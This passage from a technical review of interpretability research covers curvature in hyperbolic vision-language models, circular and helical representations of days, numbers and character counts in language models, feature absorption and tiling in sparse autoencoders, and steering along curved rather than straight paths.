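The curvature fell further when given more freedom. HyCoCLIP's vectors grew longer, which almost cancelled the change, while MERU became flatter overall. Performance changed little. HyCoCLIP-B gained about 1 point at finding the right image for a caption and lost about 0.4 points at classifying images, so good scores on these tasks do not require much curvature.

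### Hierarchy signals that remain

The hyperbolic models reflect WordNet better than CLIP in one respect. In base-size models, the angles between class names correlated with the distances between those classes in WordNet at 0.46 to 0.49, compared with 0.37 for CLIP. The highest correlation, 0.51, came from the retrained HyCoCLIP-B whose c had fallen to 0.009. Adding the difference in vector length to the angle did not detectably improve the prediction of WordNet distance, so this part of the hierarchy is in the vectors' directions rather than their lengths.

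Kim and colleagues also tested distance from the origin directly. They took 100 pairs of a specific class and its broader class from CIFAR-100, an image dataset, and counted how often the specific class had the longer vector. No released hyperbolic model did detectably better on the real pairs than on shuffled ones. In the largest gap, about 5 percentage points, the shuffled pairs scored higher. However, the test had an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 13.5 points, so it could easily have missed a smaller one.

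Other tests found weak signals in vector length. Within branches of the CIFAR-100 hierarchy, more specific concepts had slightly longer vectors in MERU-B. The hyperbolic models also tended to give the caption of a full image a longer vector than the caption of a region of it, whereas CLIP did the reverse. But adding length to angle increased the explained variation by at most about 0.2 percentage points.

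A more demanding test moved from a specific concept towards the origin and checked whether the nearest WordNet concepts became more general in the right order. All four models in the main test showed some of this order when the candidates were limited to the concept's own ancestors. When the candidates included the whole hierarchy, only the small MERU model passed the lower of two thresholds set in advance, and no model passed the higher one.

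HyCoCLIP and PHyCLIP were much better than CLIP at retrieving images for broad categories, with average precision of 0.33 to 0.34 at base size compared with 0.18 to 0.19 for CLIP and MERU. MERU is also hyperbolic but scored about the same as CLIP, so the advantage seems more likely to come from training on image regions than from curvature, though the audit did not isolate that cause.

### Why training flattens the space

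The entailment penalty can make a space flatter without teaching the model any hierarchy. In these models, the angle between a cone's axis and its side is

angle = arcsin(0.2/u) when u is above 0.2, and 90 degrees otherwise.

A concept with a u of 0.3 has a cone of 42 degrees. If training cuts c by 56% and leaves the vector unchanged, u falls to 0.2 and the cone opens to 90 degrees, its maximum. More items then fall inside it, so the penalty drops even if the model has learned nothing about which concepts are general. Caption cones had opened completely in every family, so a low rate of violations is poor evidence of hierarchy.

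In six training runs, the entailment penalty pushed the curvature down at every step of the curvature's collapse. But the penalty was not the only cause. When Kim and colleagues removed it from MERU and HyCoCLIP, the curvature still reached its limit, about 2,600 to 2,800 steps later. Early in those runs, u briefly rose to between 1.6 and 1.7, where distortion is about 1.3, and then declined, reaching about 0.1 in the two runs extended to 40,000 steps. Weight decay, a standard training method that shrinks a network's weights, may have contributed by shortening the vectors.

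Kim and colleagues do not conclude that hierarchy is absent or that hyperbolic geometry is the wrong tool. Their tests recovered hierarchies they had planted in artificial data, but the weaker signals in real models could still be part of something larger. They retrained only small and base-size models and kept the optimiser, number of embedding dimensions and data mix fixed, so a different training setup might keep u high.

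The result may not apply to language models. HELM has no entailment penalty and learns a different task, although the runs without the penalty show that a model can flatten its space without one. Kim and colleagues recommend that anyone claiming a hyperbolic hierarchy report the distribution of u, the width of the cones, and how much information vector length carries. Computing u for HELM requires only the curvatures and the lengths of the activations, so it would be an easy first check on whether curvature could have contributed to the gains.

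## Circles, helices and other curves for ordered quantities

The evidence that ordinary language models have hyperbolic distances is weak, but researchers have found a simpler kind of curvature. Activations for ordered quantities, such as days, numbers and positions along a line of text, often lie on a curve inside flat space. These curves show that some features need more than one direction, but features may still combine by addition, which is the part of the linear representation hypothesis that matters more for interpretability.

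### Circles for days and months

Engels and colleagues turned their definition of an irreducible feature into two scores for a two-dimensional cloud of points. The first is the information that one coordinate gives about the other, minimized over all rotations of the cloud. The second is the largest share of the points that a single narrow band can cover. A ring does well on both, because each coordinate narrows the other to two values and no narrow band covers most of the points. They grouped the directions that sparse autoencoders learned from GPT-2 into 1,000 clusters and ranked the clusters by the two scores combined. The cluster for weekdays ranked 9th, the one for years of the twentieth century 15th, and the one for months 28th.

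They then gave models calendar problems such as "Two days from Monday is". Among open models, Mistral 7B solved 31 of the 49 weekday problems and 125 of the 144 month problems, and Llama 3 8B solved 29 and 143. GPT-2 has the circles too, but it solved only 8 weekday problems and 10 month problems, about what guessing would achieve, so a model can evidently have a circle without being able to calculate with it.

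Engels and colleagues tested whether the two larger models use the circle. They fitted a circle to the activations for the starting day, moved Monday's point to the position of another day, such as Thursday, and set the rest of that activation to its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as swapping in the whole activation from a prompt about Thursday. When they moved the point to arbitrary places in the plane, the answer depended on the point's angle.

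The circle from the unsupervised search worked nearly as well. At layer 8 of Mistral, it put the new answer's logit above the old one's by an average of 2.01, compared with 2.58 for the circle fitted to labelled prompts. It also carried over better to other layers. Applied at layer 6, it gave a lead of 2.32, while the fitted circle had almost no effect.

These experiments show that later layers read the starting day from the circle, but not that the model adds two days by rotating the circle. At least one model does the addition another way.

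### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters add numbers below 100. They modelled the activation for a number a as a matrix times the list

a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

The first entry places the number on a line and each pair places it on a circle, so a line and one circle together make a helix. The number 37 is at the same point as 7 and 87 on the circle of period 10, and at the same point as all other odd numbers on the circle of period 2.

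They tested the fit by patching, which means inserting an activation into a run of the model on a different problem. If the helix captures what the model uses, inserting the fitted version should raise the score of the right answer about as much as inserting the real activation. The table gives the largest increase at any layer:

| Task | Real activation | Nine principal components | Helix | Polynomial |
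|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 | 2.93 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 | 4.84 |
| a mod 2 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 0.88 |
| x in x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 | 2.98 |

The helix does very well for addition and subtraction. On three other tasks it does worse than the principal components, so the activations must contain information about numbers that the helix leaves out.

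Circles suit addition because adding numbers corresponds to adding angles:

cos(2π(a + b)/T) = cos(2πa/T) cos(2πb/T) − sin(2πa/T) sin(2πb/T).

In GPT-J, the model Kantamneni and Tegmark examined most closely, attention heads copy the helices for a and b to the last token. The feed-forward layers there combine them into a helix for a + b, and later layers read the answer from it. They call this the Clock algorithm, after earlier work on small networks.

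The patching results make the helix convincing for addition, because periodic patterns alone would have been weak evidence. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) describes an LSTM, an older type of network, whose number vectors show clear peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10. The vectors for different remainders still overlap because they vary too much in other ways.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama-3.1-8B uses the same mechanism for calendar arithmetic. To find the month six months after August, it computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. The circle of months is present at the word "August". But at the last token, the model combines its two inputs at layer 18, and no circle for the answer is reliably detectable until layers 22 to 25.

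Patching activations between tasks supports this account. When Feucht and colleagues inserted the relevant part of the activation for "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". Inserting the activation for "six months after August" into an addition problem raised the probability of 14 and, oddly, of 114. Even when the model got a calendar question wrong, as with twenty months after October, it had often computed the correct sum. The addition depends heavily on 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in their feed-forward layer. Switching them off cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%.

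Llama therefore calculates with circles, but their periods match the decimal system rather than being 7 or 12. Feucht and colleagues studied only one model, so Mistral may work differently. Still, their result shows that we can't safely infer a model's method from the shape of its inputs.

### A character count in six dimensions

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) gives the most complete account of a model computing with a curve. It studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text wrapped at a fixed width. The model receives tokens, not characters, so it has to compute how many characters the current line contains, how wide the lines are and whether the next word will fit.

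Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each character count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages form a twisting curve, with 95% of its variance in six dimensions. The averages don't lie along a single direction, even though a linear probe explains 98.5% of the variance in the count.

The bends let the model distinguish neighbouring counts without using very long vectors. A straight line through activation space covers at most 180 degrees as seen from the origin, and the model's normalisation steps discard most differences in length. So 150 counts on a line would be about 1.2 degrees apart on average. Giving each count its own perpendicular dimension would separate them fully but take 150 dimensions.

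A simplified example shows what six dimensions can do. Put the 150 counts on a circle, and neighbours are 2.4 degrees apart. Now use three circles in separate planes, winding round once, twice and three times, and shrink them so that the combined vector keeps the same length. Neighbours are then 5.2 degrees apart. The cosine similarity between two counts separated by an angle θ on the first circle is

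(cos θ + cos 2θ + cos 3θ)/3.

The similarity between points falls from 1 to about −0.44 a fifth of the way round, rises to just above zero about a third of the way round, and falls again. Gurnee and colleagues found such ripples, which they call ringing, in Haiku's vectors. They show that ringing appears when a pattern in which each point resembles only its neighbours has to fit into few dimensions.

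The extra dimensions also make comparison easier. Line-break tokens carry a second curve for the width of the line, and certain attention heads rotate one curve against the other before taking dot products. If the count i and the width k each lay on a circle, at angles ωi and ωk, turning the count by ωs would give

cos(ω(i + s − k)),

which is largest when exactly s characters remain. On a one-dimensional scale, the dot product would just be i times k, and no value of that product marks the end of the line. Haiku uses several such heads with different offsets. One head alone would give similar outputs for 5 and 17 characters remaining, but their sum separates the whole range.

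In the last step, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word vary in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't.

Several interventions support this account. Removing the six dimensions for the count hurt the model's predictions substantially only where the next token was a line break. Replacing the part of the activation for a count of 42 with the average for another count changed whether the model broke the line. Gurnee and colleagues also noticed that some of the counting heads attend to "@@", which marks positions in files that record code changes. Inserting "@@" into ordinary prose diverted those heads' attention and disrupted the line break. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect. Using the mechanism to predict a failure in this way gives much stronger evidence for it than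 plotting a curve does.

### When similarity recovers distance along a curve

The character count raises the question of what distance along a curve means. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, define a feature as a set of values with a distance d between them, such as dates with the number of days between them. They assume that each value z has its own unit vector φ(z), which changes continuously with z, and that for nearby values

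cosine similarity of φ(z) and φ(z′) = g(d(z, z′)²),

where g is smooth and decreases at zero. The same g has to apply everywhere on the curve.

The squared straight-line distance between two unit vectors is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity. For a small step it is therefore about −2g′(0)d², which makes the step itself proportional to d. Adding up small steps gives their theorem:

length along the curve = √(−2g′(0)) × length in the feature.

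In the example with three circles, the constant is √(14/3), or about 2.16, so every stretch of the curve is 2.16 times as long as the corresponding stretch of a plain circle. Cosine similarity between distant points can oscillate without affecting this result, because the theorem uses only nearby points.

Modell and colleagues tested the prediction on colours and dates in an OpenAI text-embedding model and on twentieth-century years in GPT-2. Distance along the curve matched the number of days between dates with a correlation of 0.97, and the fit for colours was weaker. The years were in almost perfect order but unevenly spaced. The correlation rose to 0.99 when they replaced each year with log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year GPT-2 was released. On that scale, the decade from 1989 to 1999 is 4.6 times as long as the one from 1900 to 1910.

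The logarithmic scale is plausible, but Modell and colleagues chose it after an even scale had failed. Any smooth curve matches some scale perfectly, because the scale can be defined as length along the curve. A match is therefore informative only if the scale is simple or the researcher fixed it beforehand. Modell and colleagues also had to project the text embeddings onto a few principal components before the distances matched, and they don't think the discarded components are just noise.

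### Scoring rival shapes

Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, compare several shapes on the same activations. For each candidate, the researcher specifies the distance d(i, j) that two labelled points should have. The method then finds the matrix W that minimises

Σ ( ‖W(xᵢ − xⱼ)‖² − d(i, j)² )²

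over pairs of activations x. Points held out from the fit determine the score. The candidates were straight lines, semicircles and circles, with logarithmic or stepped versions of some of them, and separate clusters.

The models read short stories about three people and answered a question about them. Dates fitted a circle best. Durations best fitted a line with a logarithmic scale, but the durations in the test were themselves spaced logarithmically. The shape also depended on the question. When the question was who was born in spring, the same dates formed clusters at the end of the prompt instead of a circle.

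The circle is a little surprising, because working out who took a bus first requires only the order of the months from January to December. It may come more from how dates occur in text than from the task. The same text patterns also produce circles of months in simple word vectors.

Adding noise to as few as two of the dimensions identified by the method lowered accuracy, while adding the same noise to random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. This is good evidence that the model uses those dimensions, but not that it depends on the points forming a circle. Tiblias and colleagues needed 500 resamplings to rank rival shapes because their scores were often so close, and they suggest that a model may contain several equally valid shapes at once.

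Like the structural probe, the method first fits a linear map, so it can't distinguish an ellipse from a circle or measure distances in the original space.

### No trees and no negative curvature

None of these shapes is hyperbolic. Circles, helices and the character-count curve are one-dimensional, so they have no intrinsic curvature. The few surfaces in this literature have positive curvature, the opposite of hyperbolic surfaces. Tiblias and colleagues found that a sphere fitted the locations of cities slightly better than the flat and cylindrical alternatives in all three models tested. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes colours in Llama-3.1-8B as lying on a paraboloid, a bowl-shaped surface.

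None of them is a tree either, but the methods would have struggled to find one. A tree would fail the test that Engels and colleagues use for irreducible features, because its branches are not active together. Modell and colleagues list tree distances among the possible features, but their theorem is about continuous paths, and there are no such paths in a set of separate concepts.

Tiblias and colleagues do not include a tree among their candidates, although adding one would be easy. If d(i, j)² is the number of steps between concepts i and j in WordNet, their formula becomes almost the same as the structural probe's, but with squared errors instead of absolute ones. The tree would need more than the three dimensions they used. Comparing trees, clusters and curves on the same concepts would be worthwhile.

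### Whether curves contradict the linear representation hypothesis

A feature represented as a circle contradicts the claim that every feature is one-dimensional. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong form of the hypothesis "almost certainly false" for transformers, but accepts that straight directions approximate many features well. Researchers still dispute whether curves also undermine linearity itself.

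A curved feature can still be linear under Chris Olah's definition in the Anthropic update, because it can add to other features and grow stronger by scaling. Scaling moves each point of the curve along its own ray from the origin, and the rays together form a cone.

The weekday circles fit this description. Engels and colleagues found that their GPT-2 clusters vary most in intensity, so the overall shape is closer to a cone than to a ring. Olah also suggested that if a model placed midnight on Tuesday between Tuesday and Wednesday, there would be some reason to treat the week as one continuous feature. Engels and colleagues ran a similar test in Mistral and found that "very early on Monday" moved the activation towards Sunday, while "very late on Monday" moved it towards Tuesday.

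Bhalla and colleagues think that interpretability should take whole geometric objects as its basic units, alongside directions. In their model, an activation is a sum

x = f₁(m₁) + f₂(m₂) + …,

where each m is a point on a different manifold and f places it in activation space. The usual hypothesis is the special case in which every manifold is a ray. They stress that distances along a manifold carry meaning, which a list of directions leaves out. But their model is still a sum, so it keeps the property that Olah cares about most. The two sides disagree mainly about which unit gives the better description.

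The line-break study supports both views. Gurnee and colleagues could describe the character count accurately with ten dictionary features, each active over part of the range, but that description breaks one simple rotation into many separate interactions, which they call a "complexity tax". But the operations they describe are largely linear. An attention head rotates the curve with a matrix, the model makes the final decision with a flat boundary, and several heads in the first layer build the curve by adding outputs that are each nearly straight. The curve is the simpler unit when researchers know what variable it tracks, but nobody knows what that variable would be for a feature such as deception.

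*How to Track Your Tangent Space* (Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues, 2026) examines how much of an activation is curved. A point on a ray from the origin lies along the ray's direction, while a point on a circle around the origin is perpendicular to the circle's direction at that point. The researchers therefore split activations from three models into a part along the local directions and a part perpendicular to them, and applied a linear readout to each. The part along the local directions carried most of the readable content. Arithmetic was a partial exception, and in OLMo-2 7B the perpendicular part gave better results than the whole activation.

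This test may undercount curves. If a circle varies in intensity, its points fill a cone, and each point lies along one of the cone's directions. The method would classify such a circle as linear. That is consistent with Olah's definition, but it means the result can't establish how many features are one-dimensional. A linear readout could also miss content that only a nonlinear layer can use.

If the best probe direction turns as the underlying quantity changes, so that no single direction works across the whole range, that is a better sign of curvature. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) illustrates this. Linear separation doesn't settle whether a representation is curved or flat either, since it is possible on the weekday circle too.

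The more serious threat to linearity would be features that don't add. Most of the interventions on circles and counts vary one quantity at a time, so they don't test this. *The Shape of Beliefs* does consider two together, a mean μ and a spread σ, and models the activation as a fixed vector plus one curve for each:

c(μ, σ) ≈ c(μ₀, σ₀) + u(μ) + v(σ).

The sum is a good approximation but not exact, possibly because the two quantities interact.

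## What sparse autoencoders do to hierarchies and curves

Sparse autoencoders, the usual tool for finding a model's features without labels, are built on the assumption that features add. A learned dictionary of directions can reconstruct activations well even when the underlying object is a tree or a curve, so good reconstruction does not by itself support the flat picture. Training tends to leave gaps in the broad concepts of a tree and to cut a curve into many pieces.

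### Independent rays

A sparse autoencoder has an encoder, which turns an activation x into a long list of strengths f, and a decoder, which adds up directions in those proportions:

f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁), x̂ = W₂f + b₂.

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Researchers call each entry of f a latent, to keep it distinct from whatever feature of the model it corresponds to. There are many more latents than dimensions, for example 32,768 for activations with 4,096 entries. In the classic version, training minimises

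‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ.

The first term is the reconstruction error and the second is a sparsity penalty with weight λ. TopK autoencoders drop the penalty and keep only the k largest strengths. BatchTopK autoencoders keep an average of k strengths per activation across a batch.

Since strengths are never negative, each latent contributes a point on a ray from the origin. The objective does not relate latents to each other, so the assumed geometry is a sum of independent rays. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) argues that every type of sparse autoencoder builds in assumptions of this kind, and that they affect which concepts it can detect.

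### Splitting and absorption

Larger dictionaries tend to divide a concept into narrower ones, which is called feature splitting. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports one latent for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another for those starting with a capital "L". This split does little harm because both latents are easy to recognise.

They also identified a more troublesome form, feature absorption. In a dictionary for Gemma-2-2B, one latent seemed to detect tokens that start with S, but it did not activate on "short", where a latent specific to that word activated instead. The direction of this second latent was only about a fifth as similar to the "starts with S" direction as the main latent's was, but it activated about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of that direction. Deleting it greatly reduced the model's preference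 for S as the first letter. Deleting it had no significant effect if the researchers first removed its "starts with S" component.

An example with two features shows why training favours this. Suppose every animal token adds a unit vector e₁ to the activation and every dog token also adds e₂, at right angles to e₁. Let 20% of tokens be animals other than dogs and 5% be dogs. Two dictionaries reconstruct all of them perfectly:

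| Dictionary | Direction of "animal" latent | Direction of "dog" latent | Strengths on other animals | Strengths on dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | e₁ | e₂ | 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Absorbed | e₁ | e₁ + e₂ | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 |

The average total strength is 0.20 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.30 for the first dictionary and 0.25 for the second, so the second has the lower loss for any positive λ. Its encoder computes the "animal" latent by taking the dot product of the input with e₁ − e₂, which gives 1 for other animals and 0 for dogs.

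Chanin and colleagues prove that the loss falls steadily as the "dog" latent takes over more of e₁. Their proof lets that latent's direction grow to a length of √2. Many autoencoders fix every direction at length 1. The "dog" latent must then have a strength of √2, and the average is 0.271, still below 0.30. A TopK autoencoder has no penalty to reduce, but absorption frees one of its k places on every dog token.

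The absorbed dictionary has the correct directions. The vector e₁ + e₂ is a parent plus a perpendicular component, which is how hierarchical orthogonality describes a child concept. But the "animal" latent does not activate when it should, so someone who used it to find animals would miss every dog.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones. Rates were higher in wider dictionaries and in those with fewer active latents. Their measure is conservative because it counts a case only if the main latents are all inactive and one other latent clearly supplies the first-letter information instead. It also covers only first-letter categories, such as "short" belonging to the set of words starting with S, and rates could differ for taxonomies such as animals and dogs.

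A sparsity penalty can also remove the children and keep the parent. *HiPACE* (2026) uses "absorption" for this opposite outcome, in which a dictionary represents apples, bananas and pears by a shared "fruit" direction. If k children are active and each has a component of length α beyond the shared direction, omitting those components adds kα² to the error and reduces the number of active latents by k − 1. This lowers the total loss when λ, the penalty per active latent, exceeds α²k/(k − 1), which is 0.375 for three children with α = 0.5.

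### Training that preserves the parent

The best-known remedy is the Matryoshka autoencoder. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) train one dictionary to reconstruct each activation several times, first with a small group of latents and then with larger groups that contain it. The reconstruction loss is the sum of these errors. Suppose the smallest group contains the "animal" latent but not the "dog" latent. If "animal" doesn't activate on dogs, that group's squared error on each dog token rises from 1 to 2. Absorption reduces the sparsity penalty on the same token by at most λ, so it lowers the total loss only if λ is above 1.

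Bussmann and colleagues tested a Matryoshka sparse autoencoder on Gemma-2-2B, with 65,536 latents in five nested groups. With an average of 40 active latents, its absorption rate was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for a BatchTopK autoencoder. It used one latent to represent each first letter instead of three. It explained 70% of the variance in the activations, compared with 72% for BatchTopK, and took about 50% longer to train.

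The nested groups encourage general latents to come first but don't record which latents are parents of which. Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025) add these parent-child links in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, following the geometry that Park and colleagues described. Each top-level latent has its own small autoencoder, which runs only when that latent is active and activates at most one child latent. On Gemma-2-2B, this design improved reconstruction and reduced both absorption and duplication between languages. About 4.2 of the eight strongest latents at the end of an English sentence were missing from the top eight for its French translation, compared with 4.9 for an ordinary autoencoder. The improvement in reconstruction is less impressive than it looks because the hierarchical design had as many top-level latents as the ordinary one,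 plus 16 or 64 children for each.

Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, learn each latent's parent during training and allow a child to be active only when its parent is. They also show why co-activation alone is a poor test of hierarchy. In one of their dictionaries, a latent for time words such as "today" was faintly active whenever a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat" was, so the political latent passed as a child of the time latent. They therefore also require that a probe trained to detect the child point in a direction similar to both the parent's and the child's, as expected if a child's vector contains its parent's.

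On GPT-2 Small, the tree design found substantially more pairs that met the second condition than other autoencoders. This comparison somewhat favours the tree design, because its training objective encourages the alignment that the test measures. Compared with the Matryoshka design, it had about as little absorption and better reconstruction, but more of its latents were never active. Matching pursuit, a design meant to make child directions perpendicular to their parents', did worse on absorption than a plain TopK autoencoder.

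Absorption can be reduced without an explicit hierarchy. *C²R* (2026) adds a training penalty to a BatchTopK autoencoder on Gemma-2-2B, which cut the absorption rate from 0.199 to 0.059. A stronger penalty cut it to 0.043 but made the autoencoder slightly less faithful to the model's outputs. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) reports consistent reductions from disrupting which words occur together in the training text. The gaps in parent latents shrink when the autoencoder's training method changes and the language model stays the same, so they are largely a product of that method.

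### Tiling a circle

A circle around the origin gives the sparsity penalty a similar opportunity. Two non-negative latents can reach only the wedge between their directions, so a dictionary needs at least three to cover the circle. More than three is cheaper. For a circle of radius 1 and evenly spaced directions, the figures are:

| Latents | Average total strength for exact reconstruction | Variance explained with one latent active at a time |
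|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.27 | 82% |
| 8 | 1.05 | 95% |
| 24 | 1.006 | 99.4% |

The total strength can never fall below 1, so each extra latent helps less than the one before. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained autoencoders with 4, 8 and 24 latents on a toy circle. The larger ones lowered their loss slightly by tiling the circle, with each latent covering one stretch. They worry that a dictionary could use many of its latents this way, leaving fewer for rarer features.

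The last column shows why a dictionary that reconstructs activations well is weak evidence for flatness. Twenty-four separate rays explain almost all the variance of a circle, although the quantity the circle represents has no single direction. Someone inspecting the latents one at a time would see 24 narrow concepts. The same applies to trees. Both dictionaries for animals and dogs reconstruct the activations perfectly, but neither indicates that one concept includes the other.

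### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues model an activation as a sum of points on several manifolds, and they distinguish three ways a dictionary can represent one of these manifolds. In capture, a small fixed set of latents spans the manifold's subspace and is active at every point on the manifold. In shattering, each latent covers its own patch, and the patches barely overlap. In dilution, several redundant latents are active at each point, and the set changes gradually along the manifold.

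They tested this on synthetic data with 48 known manifolds: six versions each of circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, discs and line segments. Each data point was the sum of points from four of these manifolds in 128 dimensions. TopK autoencoders with 512 latents shattered the manifolds when few latents could be active at once, captured them best at an intermediate limit, and diluted them at high limits. The best limit was reportedly about four, which is surprising because four of these shapes together occupy about ten dimensions on average. The benchmark also centres its circles on the origin, so two non-negative latents cannot reach every point on a circle, however well the autoencoder is trained.

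For real activations, they trained five types of autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B and analysed those that explained more than 85% of the variance. For each manifold, they then added the most useful latents one at a time. Reconstruction kept improving well after the number of latents exceeded the number of dimensions the manifold occupies, which is the pattern of dilution. Individual latents responded to particular days of the week. On the manifold of calendar years, some latents responded to the last digit and others to the decade. Matryoshka autoencoders were among the five types, so nested training doesn't seem to stop a dictionary from fragmenting curves. The ten latents that describe the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku are another example of tiling.

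### Putting the pieces back together

If a curve is spread over many latents, a researcher has to work out which ones belong together. Engels and colleagues grouped latents with similar directions, which was enough to find the weekday circle in GPT-2. Bhalla and colleagues argue that this can fail, because latents that span a plane may be perpendicular and latents on distant parts of a curve may point in quite different directions. They use patterns of activity instead. Let sᵢ be +1 when latent i is active and −1 when it is not. They fit an Ising model, which physicists devised to describe magnets:

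P(s) ∝ exp( Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σ hᵢ sᵢ ).

Each h accounts for how often a latent is active. Each J measures how strongly two latents are linked after accounting for all the others. It is positive if they tend to be active together and negative if they exclude each other. Capture should produce positive links, shattering should produce negative ones, and dilution should produce a mixture. The method groups latents by the size of J, ignoring its sign, and checks whether each group's activation strengths vary in only a few dimensions.

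In a small test on latents already known to represent colours, days and temperatures, with three latents per group, J and a simpler measure of co-activation separated the groups most clearly, while similarity of direction did not. Applied without labels, the method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias in Llama, and found a new group for the degree of measurement uncertainty in scientific text. Bhalla and colleagues call this regrouping "a workaround, not a solution", because latents that respond to several things make the links less clear.

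The children of one parent in a hierarchy also tend to exclude each other. In the autoencoders of Cao and colleagues, siblings were active together less than 3% of the time. Negative links could therefore come from the pieces of a curve or from separate categories such as mammals, birds and fish. The check on dimensions helps distinguish the two if there are many categories, but three categories fit in a plane, just as a circle does.

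### The dictionary and the model

Comparing sparse autoencoders trained on the same activations helps to distinguish their effects from the model's own structure. Bhalla and colleagues found that different types of autoencoder learned directions that matched poorly, and that their latents' activity on random text matched only a little better. On inputs from a single manifold, the activity matched closely. Individual latents therefore depend heavily on the choice of autoencoder, but the shape they represent together comes from the model.

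This agreement is partly automatic, because any dictionary that reconstructs the activations well has to preserve their shape. The agreement doesn't show that the model computes with the curve as a unit. Showing that takes interventions like those on the weekday circle. It also can't reveal hyperbolic distances, because these autoencoders measure their errors with ordinary Euclidean distance.

*Structuring Sparsity* (2026) introduced block-sparse featurizers and applied them to vision models. They divide the latents into small blocks and limit the number of active blocks rather than active latents. As *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) explains, one block can then represent an entire colour circle, which should in theory reduce tiling. But a block identifies only a subspace. If that subspace is a plane, a researcher still has to examine the points in it to tell a circle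 from a filled disc, or from three sibling categories at the corners of a triangle.

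## Steering along curves compared with steering along straight lines

Fitted curves and learned dictionaries describe where activations lie. Steering can show whether the model responds to that shape, because a researcher can move an activation along the curve or along a straight line and compare the outputs. Several studies in 2026 did this, and most found that curved paths give cleaner outputs partway between two values. The case for curves is weaker when only the final value matters, and some studies could have used stronger straight-line baselines.

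### A straight path across the week

Linear steering, as described earlier, replaces an activation h with

h + αv,

where α is the strength and v could be the average activation for Thursday minus the average for Monday. As α rises from 0 to 1, an activation at the Monday average moves in a straight line to the Thursday average.

Suppose the seven weekdays lie evenly on a circle of radius 1. Monday and Thursday are three steps apart, so the midpoint of the straight path between them is cos(3π/7), or about 0.22, from the centre, far from every weekday. The midpoint between neighbouring days is about 0.90 from the centre, so the straight path between them stays close to the circle.

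A curved path changes the angle instead. If s(u) = (cos u, sin u) is the point at angle u, the path from angle u₀ to angle u₁ is

π(t) = s((1 − t)u₀ + tu₁),

with t running from 0 to 1. Every point on it is exactly 1 from the centre.

Suppose, for example, that the model scores each day by five times the dot product between the activation and that day's point. Halfway along the curved path, Tuesday and Wednesday each get a probability of 48%. Halfway along the straight path, they get 29% each, Monday and Thursday get 14% each, and the other three days share the remaining 14%. The straight path makes the model less certain, though the two most likely days are still the right ones.

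A fixed vector causes a different problem when it is applied to another day. Adding the Monday-to-Tuesday vector to Thursday turns the activation 18 degrees back towards Wednesday, instead of forward to Friday, and moves it out to 1.76 from the centre.

### When correcting the length would be enough

A simple fix, which works on a single circle, is to stretch the steered vector back to its usual length. Stretching every point of the straight path out to radius 1 gives the same route as the curved path, although the activation passes both Tuesday and Wednesday in the middle 11% of the straight path.

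The correction has to restore the distance from the circle's centre, not the length of the whole activation. Suppose the activation also has a part of length 3, at right angles to the circle's plane, that encodes other things. The full length is then 3.16 on the circle and 3.01 at the midpoint of the straight path. Restoring the full length stretches the vector by 5%, which increases the distance from the circle's centre only from 0.22 to 0.23, still far below the radius of 1. A researcher who wants to correct the radius needs to know the circle's plane and centre, which is most of what a curved method has to learn.

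Correcting the activation's length can't help if the curve bends through enough extra dimensions. If the seven weekdays are placed on the earlier simplified model of a character count, with three circles that wind round once, twice and three times, all seven are equally far apart. At the midpoint of the straight path from Monday to Thursday, the activation has a dot product of 0.42 with each of those two days and −0.17 with every other day. Multiplying the activation by a positive number can't change this ranking, so the prediction jumps from Monday to Thursday without passing through Tuesday or Wednesday.

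### Three measures of length

Wurgaft and colleagues treat steering as a choice about how to measure the length of a path through activation space. Once a researcher has chosen the matrix G in the length formula given earlier, the steering path is the shortest path between the two ends. They define three versions of G:

- flat: G(h) = I
- from observed activations: G(h) = I / (a p(h) + b)
- from outputs: G(h) = J(h)ᵀ g J(h) + εI

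Here I is the identity matrix, p(h) is proportional to how often activations occur near h, and a and b are positive constants. J describes how the output changes with the activation, g measures distances between outputs, and ε is a small number that keeps every length above zero.

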